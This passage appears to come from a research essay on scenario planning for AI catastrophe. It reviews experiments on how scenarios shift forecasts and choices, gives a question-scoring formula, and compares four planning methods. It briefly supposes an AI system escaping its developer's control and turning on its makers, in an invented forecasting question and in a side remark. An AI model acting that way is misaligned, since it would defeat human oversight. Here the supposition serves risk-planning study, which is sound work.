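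Influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues recount that the UK's preparations didn't allow for people without symptoms spreading a disease, as happened with COVID-19. A detailed plan for a likely threat can still fail if the threat that arrives differs in one respect.

The main reply is that resilience requires society to survive the initial damage and have time to learn from it. Some AI catastrophes might allow neither. In the pilot, most of the rated capabilities were useful in global catastrophes short of extinction or permanent collapse, but the existential scenarios added one group of capabilities that no other scenario needed: containing AI models, the computing power they run on, the places where people use them and the infrastructure around them. A government that funded only the capabilities useful in every scenario would lack these. Narayanan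 and Kapoor could answer that the pilot found a need for these capabilities because the team had included existential scenarios in its library. The pilot can't settle whether such scenarios are realistic enough to justify the spending.

Resilience doesn't remove the need for scenarios either, because a budget can't cover every general defence. The health ministry's second software supplier is a typical resilience measure, and one coarse scenario of a long outage nearly justifies it on its own. But if both suppliers run their systems on the same AI model, a single attack or fault could stop both. The ministry would notice this only by working through an outage in more detail.

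## Comparing scenario approaches

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from people describing their own successes with them. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention*, a critique of research on scenario planning, calls such accounts "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint" because they show neither a method's limits nor why it works. It draws on a failed case instead. The California water agency changed its plan after RAND's analysis, but it might have done the same after reading a good memo about climate change.

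### What a fair test needs

Suppose the regulator choosing between audits and a shutdown power wants to know whether a story or a set of five worlds would help its officials more. A fair test would assign the officials at random to three groups and give each group the same decision, facts and amount of time. One group would read the story, another the five worlds, and the third an ordinary briefing with no scenarios. Comparing the first two groups with the third would show whether the scenarios had helped or the officials had just benefited from a day spent thinking about AI.

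The regulator would also have to choose a measure of success in advance. There are at least five:

- **Accuracy:** how close the officials' forecasts are to what happens.
- **Breadth:** how many relevantly different futures they consider.
- **Change in beliefs:** whether their probabilities or their confidence move.
- **Change in choices:** whether they pick a different option.
- **Quality of choices:** whether the option they pick serves their goals better.

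A method can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. For example, a frightening story might change every official's choice but make each choice worse. The quality of choices is the hardest to measure, because a good choice can turn out badly through bad luck. Researchers often avoid this problem by using invented tasks in which they can calculate how well each option would do.

### Effects on confidence and accuracy

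Advocates of scenario planning often claim that it reduces overconfidence. The first two experiments on this reached opposite conclusions. In 1993, Paul Schoemaker asked business students to forecast figures such as profit margins and market shares, with a range around each forecast. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. But he had no control group, so they might have widened their ranges anyway on a second attempt.

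Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 people one scenario, two scenarios or, as a control, none, and asked for forecasts covering the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident, and reading two did not undo the effect. These results may differ from Schoemaker's because of the control group, or because Schoemaker's students knew more about their subject. The studies also used different measures, and a person can feel surer of a forecast while still giving a wide range around it.

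In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) tested how scenarios affect both forecast accuracy and decisions. They showed 68 business students the past 20 weeks of demand for six phones and tablets, and asked them to forecast the next week's demand and decide how many of each to make. One group saw only the demand figures. The other two also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, written in mild language for one group and strong language for the other.

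| Group | Average forecast error (units) | Share of demand met | Expected sales (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 44.9% | 665 |
| Mild scenarios | 24.3 | 42.2% | 628 |
| Strong scenarios | 23.4 | 42.6% | 643 |

The students with scenarios made forecast errors about 40 per cent larger, and their production decisions were worse as a result. They seem to have paid attention to whichever scenario matched the latest change in demand and ignored the other. If demand had just risen, they believed the optimistic scenario and expected demand to stay high. The scenarios did not reduce overconfidence either. All three groups greatly underestimated how much demand could vary.

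This is a reason not to assume that a pair of opposite scenarios will balance each other, but the task put scenarios at a disadvantage. The researchers generated demand by varying it randomly around a fixed level of 125 units, so the stories about suppliers and customers contained no useful information and were best ignored. Someone planning for advanced AI has no stable record to rely on. Goodwin and colleagues suggest giving the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios to separate groups, so that each receives proper attention.

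### Effects on choices

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied experts instead of students. They ran three workshops with American transport agencies, which were deciding how to invest in roads, ports and railways for the next 30 years. Each expert first judged the investments without a scenario. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert one of three or four scenarios, each with a detailed narrative, charts and a video. The experts judged the investments again after working through their scenario, and in two workshops they did so a third time after seeing the other groups' judgments.

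In the second workshop, held at an ocean port, the experts' average confidence barely changed, from 81.1 per cent before the scenarios to 81.4 per cent after them. The experts changed 198 of their 285 judgements, either by switching their recommendation or by becoming more or less sure of it, but these changes mostly cancelled out.

Whether experts came to see an investment more or less favourably depended on the scenario. When they changed their view of an investment that their group considered useful in its scenario, 63 per cent of the changes were in the investment's favour, compared with 47 per cent of changes overall. Officials who have read only Take-Off may therefore give different advice from colleagues who have read only Slow Burn. The effect is partly a result of the study's design, however, because the people who voted an investment useful then judged it again themselves.

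In the third workshop, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing, from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for later. Support for specific projects fell from 65 to 50 per cent after the experts saw several scenarios, and support for one of the more flexible options rose from 12 to 23 per cent. None of the workshops had a control group, so a day of discussion without scenarios might have had the same effect.

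Phadnis and colleagues also found that experts were less likely to change judgements they had been certain about. In each of the first two workshops, just over 36 per cent of those certain judgements changed after one scenario, compared with 56 per cent of all judgements in the first workshop and 71 per cent in the second. The researchers suggest that scenarios may have to be highly elaborate, with convincing arguments for how events could unfold, to influence experienced executives. But research on the conjunction fallacy shows that elaborate scenarios can also persuade people for bad reasons.

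Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) compared scenarios with forecasts in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*. They asked two groups to recommend a way of managing a fishery under great uncertainty, using a decision tool to explore a wide range of options. One group's tool gave best-estimate probabilities and the other's gave alternative scenarios, according to a project description that seems to be for this study, by CRED, a research centre on environmental decisions.

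The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that did well across the range of futures. Gong and colleagues think this was largely because scenarios drew attention to the worst cases. Whether this is an improvement depends on how accurate the probabilities are. If scenarios led the regulator to choose the shutdown power instead of audits, its expected loss would rise from 3.4 to 4.0 if its probabilities were right, but the choice might protect it from a disaster if they were badly wrong.

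*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently, for example as gains instead of losses. Scenario planning also had a more positive effect on decision quality than traditional planning tools did, but, as Phadnis and colleagues note, the students rated their own decisions. In Goodwin's experiment, students who were given scenarios rated them above 4 out of 5 for usefulness, even though they made worse forecasts than students without them.

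In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) used a business game in which players had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Players who used several scenarios were more willing to switch, because the exercise helped them believe in a new strategy. The size of the benefit depended on how well a player had been doing before. The game always rewarded change, so it can't show whether scenarios would also lead people to abandon a strategy they should keep.

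### How strong the evidence is

There is little research to draw on. Phadnis and colleagues searched the literature and found only three experiments on how scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all with students. They also found a field study in which companies that used scenarios grew faster and made more money, but successful companies may be more likely to pay for scenario planning.

The European Environment Agency's review of scenarios in public policy, *Looking back on looking forward*, found a similar shortage of research. It adds that even well-crafted scenarios can fail to affect policy if their information is irrelevant, key people don't support them, or the organisation has no routine way to use them. A laboratory experiment can't reveal most of these failures, because the researchers choose the decision and everyone has agreed to take part.

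A change in how people make decisions is also easy to mistake for an improvement. *Effects of scenarios on decision-making quality in early design* describes an earlier study in which scenario planning made people less spontaneous but more intuitive and more dependent on others, changes that could make their decisions better or worse.

The experiments therefore give fairly good evidence that scenarios can change people's choices, but mixed evidence that they improve those choices. The evidence that scenarios make forecasts more accurate is weaker still. Most participants were students, and most used scenarios only once.

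### Scoring a question before anyone knows the answer

People preparing for an AI catastrophe can ask which future events would most change their minds, since they can't wait for a catastrophe to find out which scenario was most useful. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, did this in 2024 with conditional trees. These are diagrams of linked questions in which each forecast depends on the answers to earlier questions. A question scores high if its answer would greatly change a forecast of AI catastrophe.

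One simple score is the average squared change in the forecast. If C is a catastrophe, the score of a yes-or-no question is:

P(yes) × [P(C | yes) − P(C)]² + P(no) × [P(C | no) − P(C)]²

Suppose an expert puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 5 per cent and considers four invented questions about the years before 2030.

| Question | Chance of yes | Forecast if yes | Forecast if no | Score |
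|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI system escape its developer's control and cause a billion dollars of damage? | 10% | 23% | 3% | 0.0036 |
| Will AI systems do most AI research without human help? | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0.0016 |
| Will an AI system reach a certain score on a new benchmark? | 50% | 6% | 4% | 0.0001 |
| Will the escape in the first question happen at a named company in a named month? | 0.1% | 23% | 5.0% | 0.00003 |

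The first and last questions describe the same sort of event, and a yes to either would change the expert's forecast in the same way. Naming the company and the month makes a yes so unlikely that the score falls by a factor of about 110. Extra detail is worth adding to a question only if it makes the answer much more informative.

The score is related to the value of information but isn't identical to it. If the best policy changes when the probability of catastrophe reaches 15 per cent, the second question can't affect the decision, because the forecast would be at most 9 per cent whatever the answer. The last question could, despite its tiny score. A funder choosing what to research might use the score, while a regulator with a specific decision to make should also check whether an answer could move the forecast across the threshold.

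Both measures rely on what experts believe now. An expert who is wrong about what an escape would imply will score the first question wrongly, and readers can't detect the mistake from a high score.

### Measuring how different the scenarios are

Diversity is another property that planners can measure without waiting. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, use a computer to generate scenarios that differ in ways the analyst has specified. The analyst describes the current situation, the events that could change it and what each actor wants. The analyst also lists the "drivers", the facts that distinguish one future from another, and the organisation's concerns. The program then searches every chain of events up to a set length and keeps those that meet four conditions:

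- **Plausible:** the events are connected, and each actor has a reason for what it does.
- **Consistent:** the chain never breaks a rule set by the analyst.
- **Relevant:** at least one of the organisation's concerns ends up different from how it started.
- **Challenging:** the drivers don't end up as the organisation expects.

The program returns one chain for each final combination of drivers, so the reader doesn't get several versions of the same future. In a simplified example about Shell in 1972, the drivers are whether the oil cartel stays united and whether there is a war in the Middle East. In one scenario, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel and the cartel imposes an embargo. The program rejects a version that stops before the embargo, because the American economy hasn't changed at that point, so the story isn't relevant to Shell.

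Abdelwahed and colleagues tested the program on six countries as they stood on 1 January 2021. The countries form 15 pairs, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations of pairs at war. With at most five events per story, the program produced eight scenarios, in which five different pairs went to war. Those five included all three pairs that actually went to war in the next five years. Five pairs chosen at random would include those three only about 2 per cent of the time. Chance is an easy standard to beat, though, because a well-informed person in 2021 could have named the most hostile pairs without a computer, and the researchers built the model after the wars had begun. In a second test, on shipping, the program's scenarios included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

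The definition of relevance is useful because a computer can check it, but it isn't the same as decision relevance. A scenario passes if it changes something the organisation cares about, even if the organisation should do the same thing either way. The program also rejects futures in which nothing of concern changes, such as the regulator's "no incident" future, which has a probability of 0.8. The regulator needs that future because without it, it would overlook the cost of precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

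The UK government's five worlds show that a more diverse pair of scenarios is not always more relevant to a decision. A planner could measure the distance between two worlds by adding up the differences between their six scores. By this measure, Open Frontier and Take-Off are 12 points apart, but both strengthen the health ministry's case for a second software supplier. Open Frontier and Slow Burn are only 9 points apart, but the case is weak in Slow Burn.

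In 2016, Carlsen and colleagues proposed choosing small sets of scenarios that are diverse and also show where a policy is vulnerable. An analyst could, for instance, use scenario discovery to find futures in which audits fail, then select the failures that differ most from each other. The regulator would then see several different weaknesses rather than repeated examples of one. It would still need some futures in which audits succeed, to judge whether the weaknesses are worth fixing.

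### Joining scenarios to forecasts

J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock have proposed using scenarios to choose forecasting questions. The forecasts then help planners judge which future is becoming more likely.

Suppose a planner thinks Open Frontier and Slow Burn are equally likely and ignores the other worlds. The planner estimates a 60 per cent chance that a freely downloadable AI model will match the best private one by the end of next year if the world is heading for Open Frontier, and a 20 per cent chance if it is heading for Slow Burn. If one does, the probability of Open Frontier rises to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 75 per cent. The ministry could decide in advance to order a second supplier at that point.

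Sarma and colleagues also want to integrate forecasting with scenario planning, and say that this rarely happens without direction from senior officials. They warn that too few AGI forecasts have been settled to show whose probabilities are reliable. Short-term questions would help build a record, but a good record on them may be weak evidence of skill at forecasting a catastrophe, just as the grades for *AI 2027*'s first year are weak evidence about whether an AI would turn on its makers. The question about downloadable models works only if the planner is right about how likely the answer is in each world, and nobody can check that against past cases.

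### The four methods side by side

| Method | Decision it serves | Sensible level of detail | Cost | Typical failure | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World set | Testing a strategy under different conditions | A few worlds with coarse differences, plus details for the user's own field | Months of work by a team and outside experts | Too broad to favour any option | Experiments on using several scenarios, none on AI |
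| Narrative | Finding gaps in a plan | One page to find a gap, more only where the conclusion depends on it | Low for a page, very high for a long story | Readers take one story for the likely future | Experiments on the failure, examples of the benefit |
| Harm pathway | Releasing a model or choosing a safeguard | Steps that experts can estimate and safeguards can block | Up to a month of experts' part-time work per model | Missing routes to the harm | Experiments on the failure, a small trial with cybersecurity experts |
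| Scenario discovery | Choosing or repairing a policy | Usually two or three conditions | A computer model and many runs | The model leaves out what matters | Applied cases and some behavioural experiments |

The entries rest on evidence of very different quality. Experiments show that people overrate detailed stories and forget what a list omits, which supports the typical failures given for narratives and harm pathways. Experiments with several scenarios are most relevant to world sets, though their scenarios were often much simpler than those a government would use. Parker and colleagues evaluated scenario discovery through behavioural experiments and interviews with decision makers, but the water agency is a clearer example of the method changing a real plan. The columns on decisions and detail rest on argument, and the costs come from a few teams' reports.

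None of the experiments on fisheries, freight, phones and business strategy directly compares scenario approaches on AI risk, and none shows whether a single story works better than a set of worlds. The UK government could run such a comparison when it next sends scenarios to its departments. Some teams would receive the five worlds, some a single story and some a plain briefing with the same facts. Each team would record its choice and reasons before seeing what the others had read.
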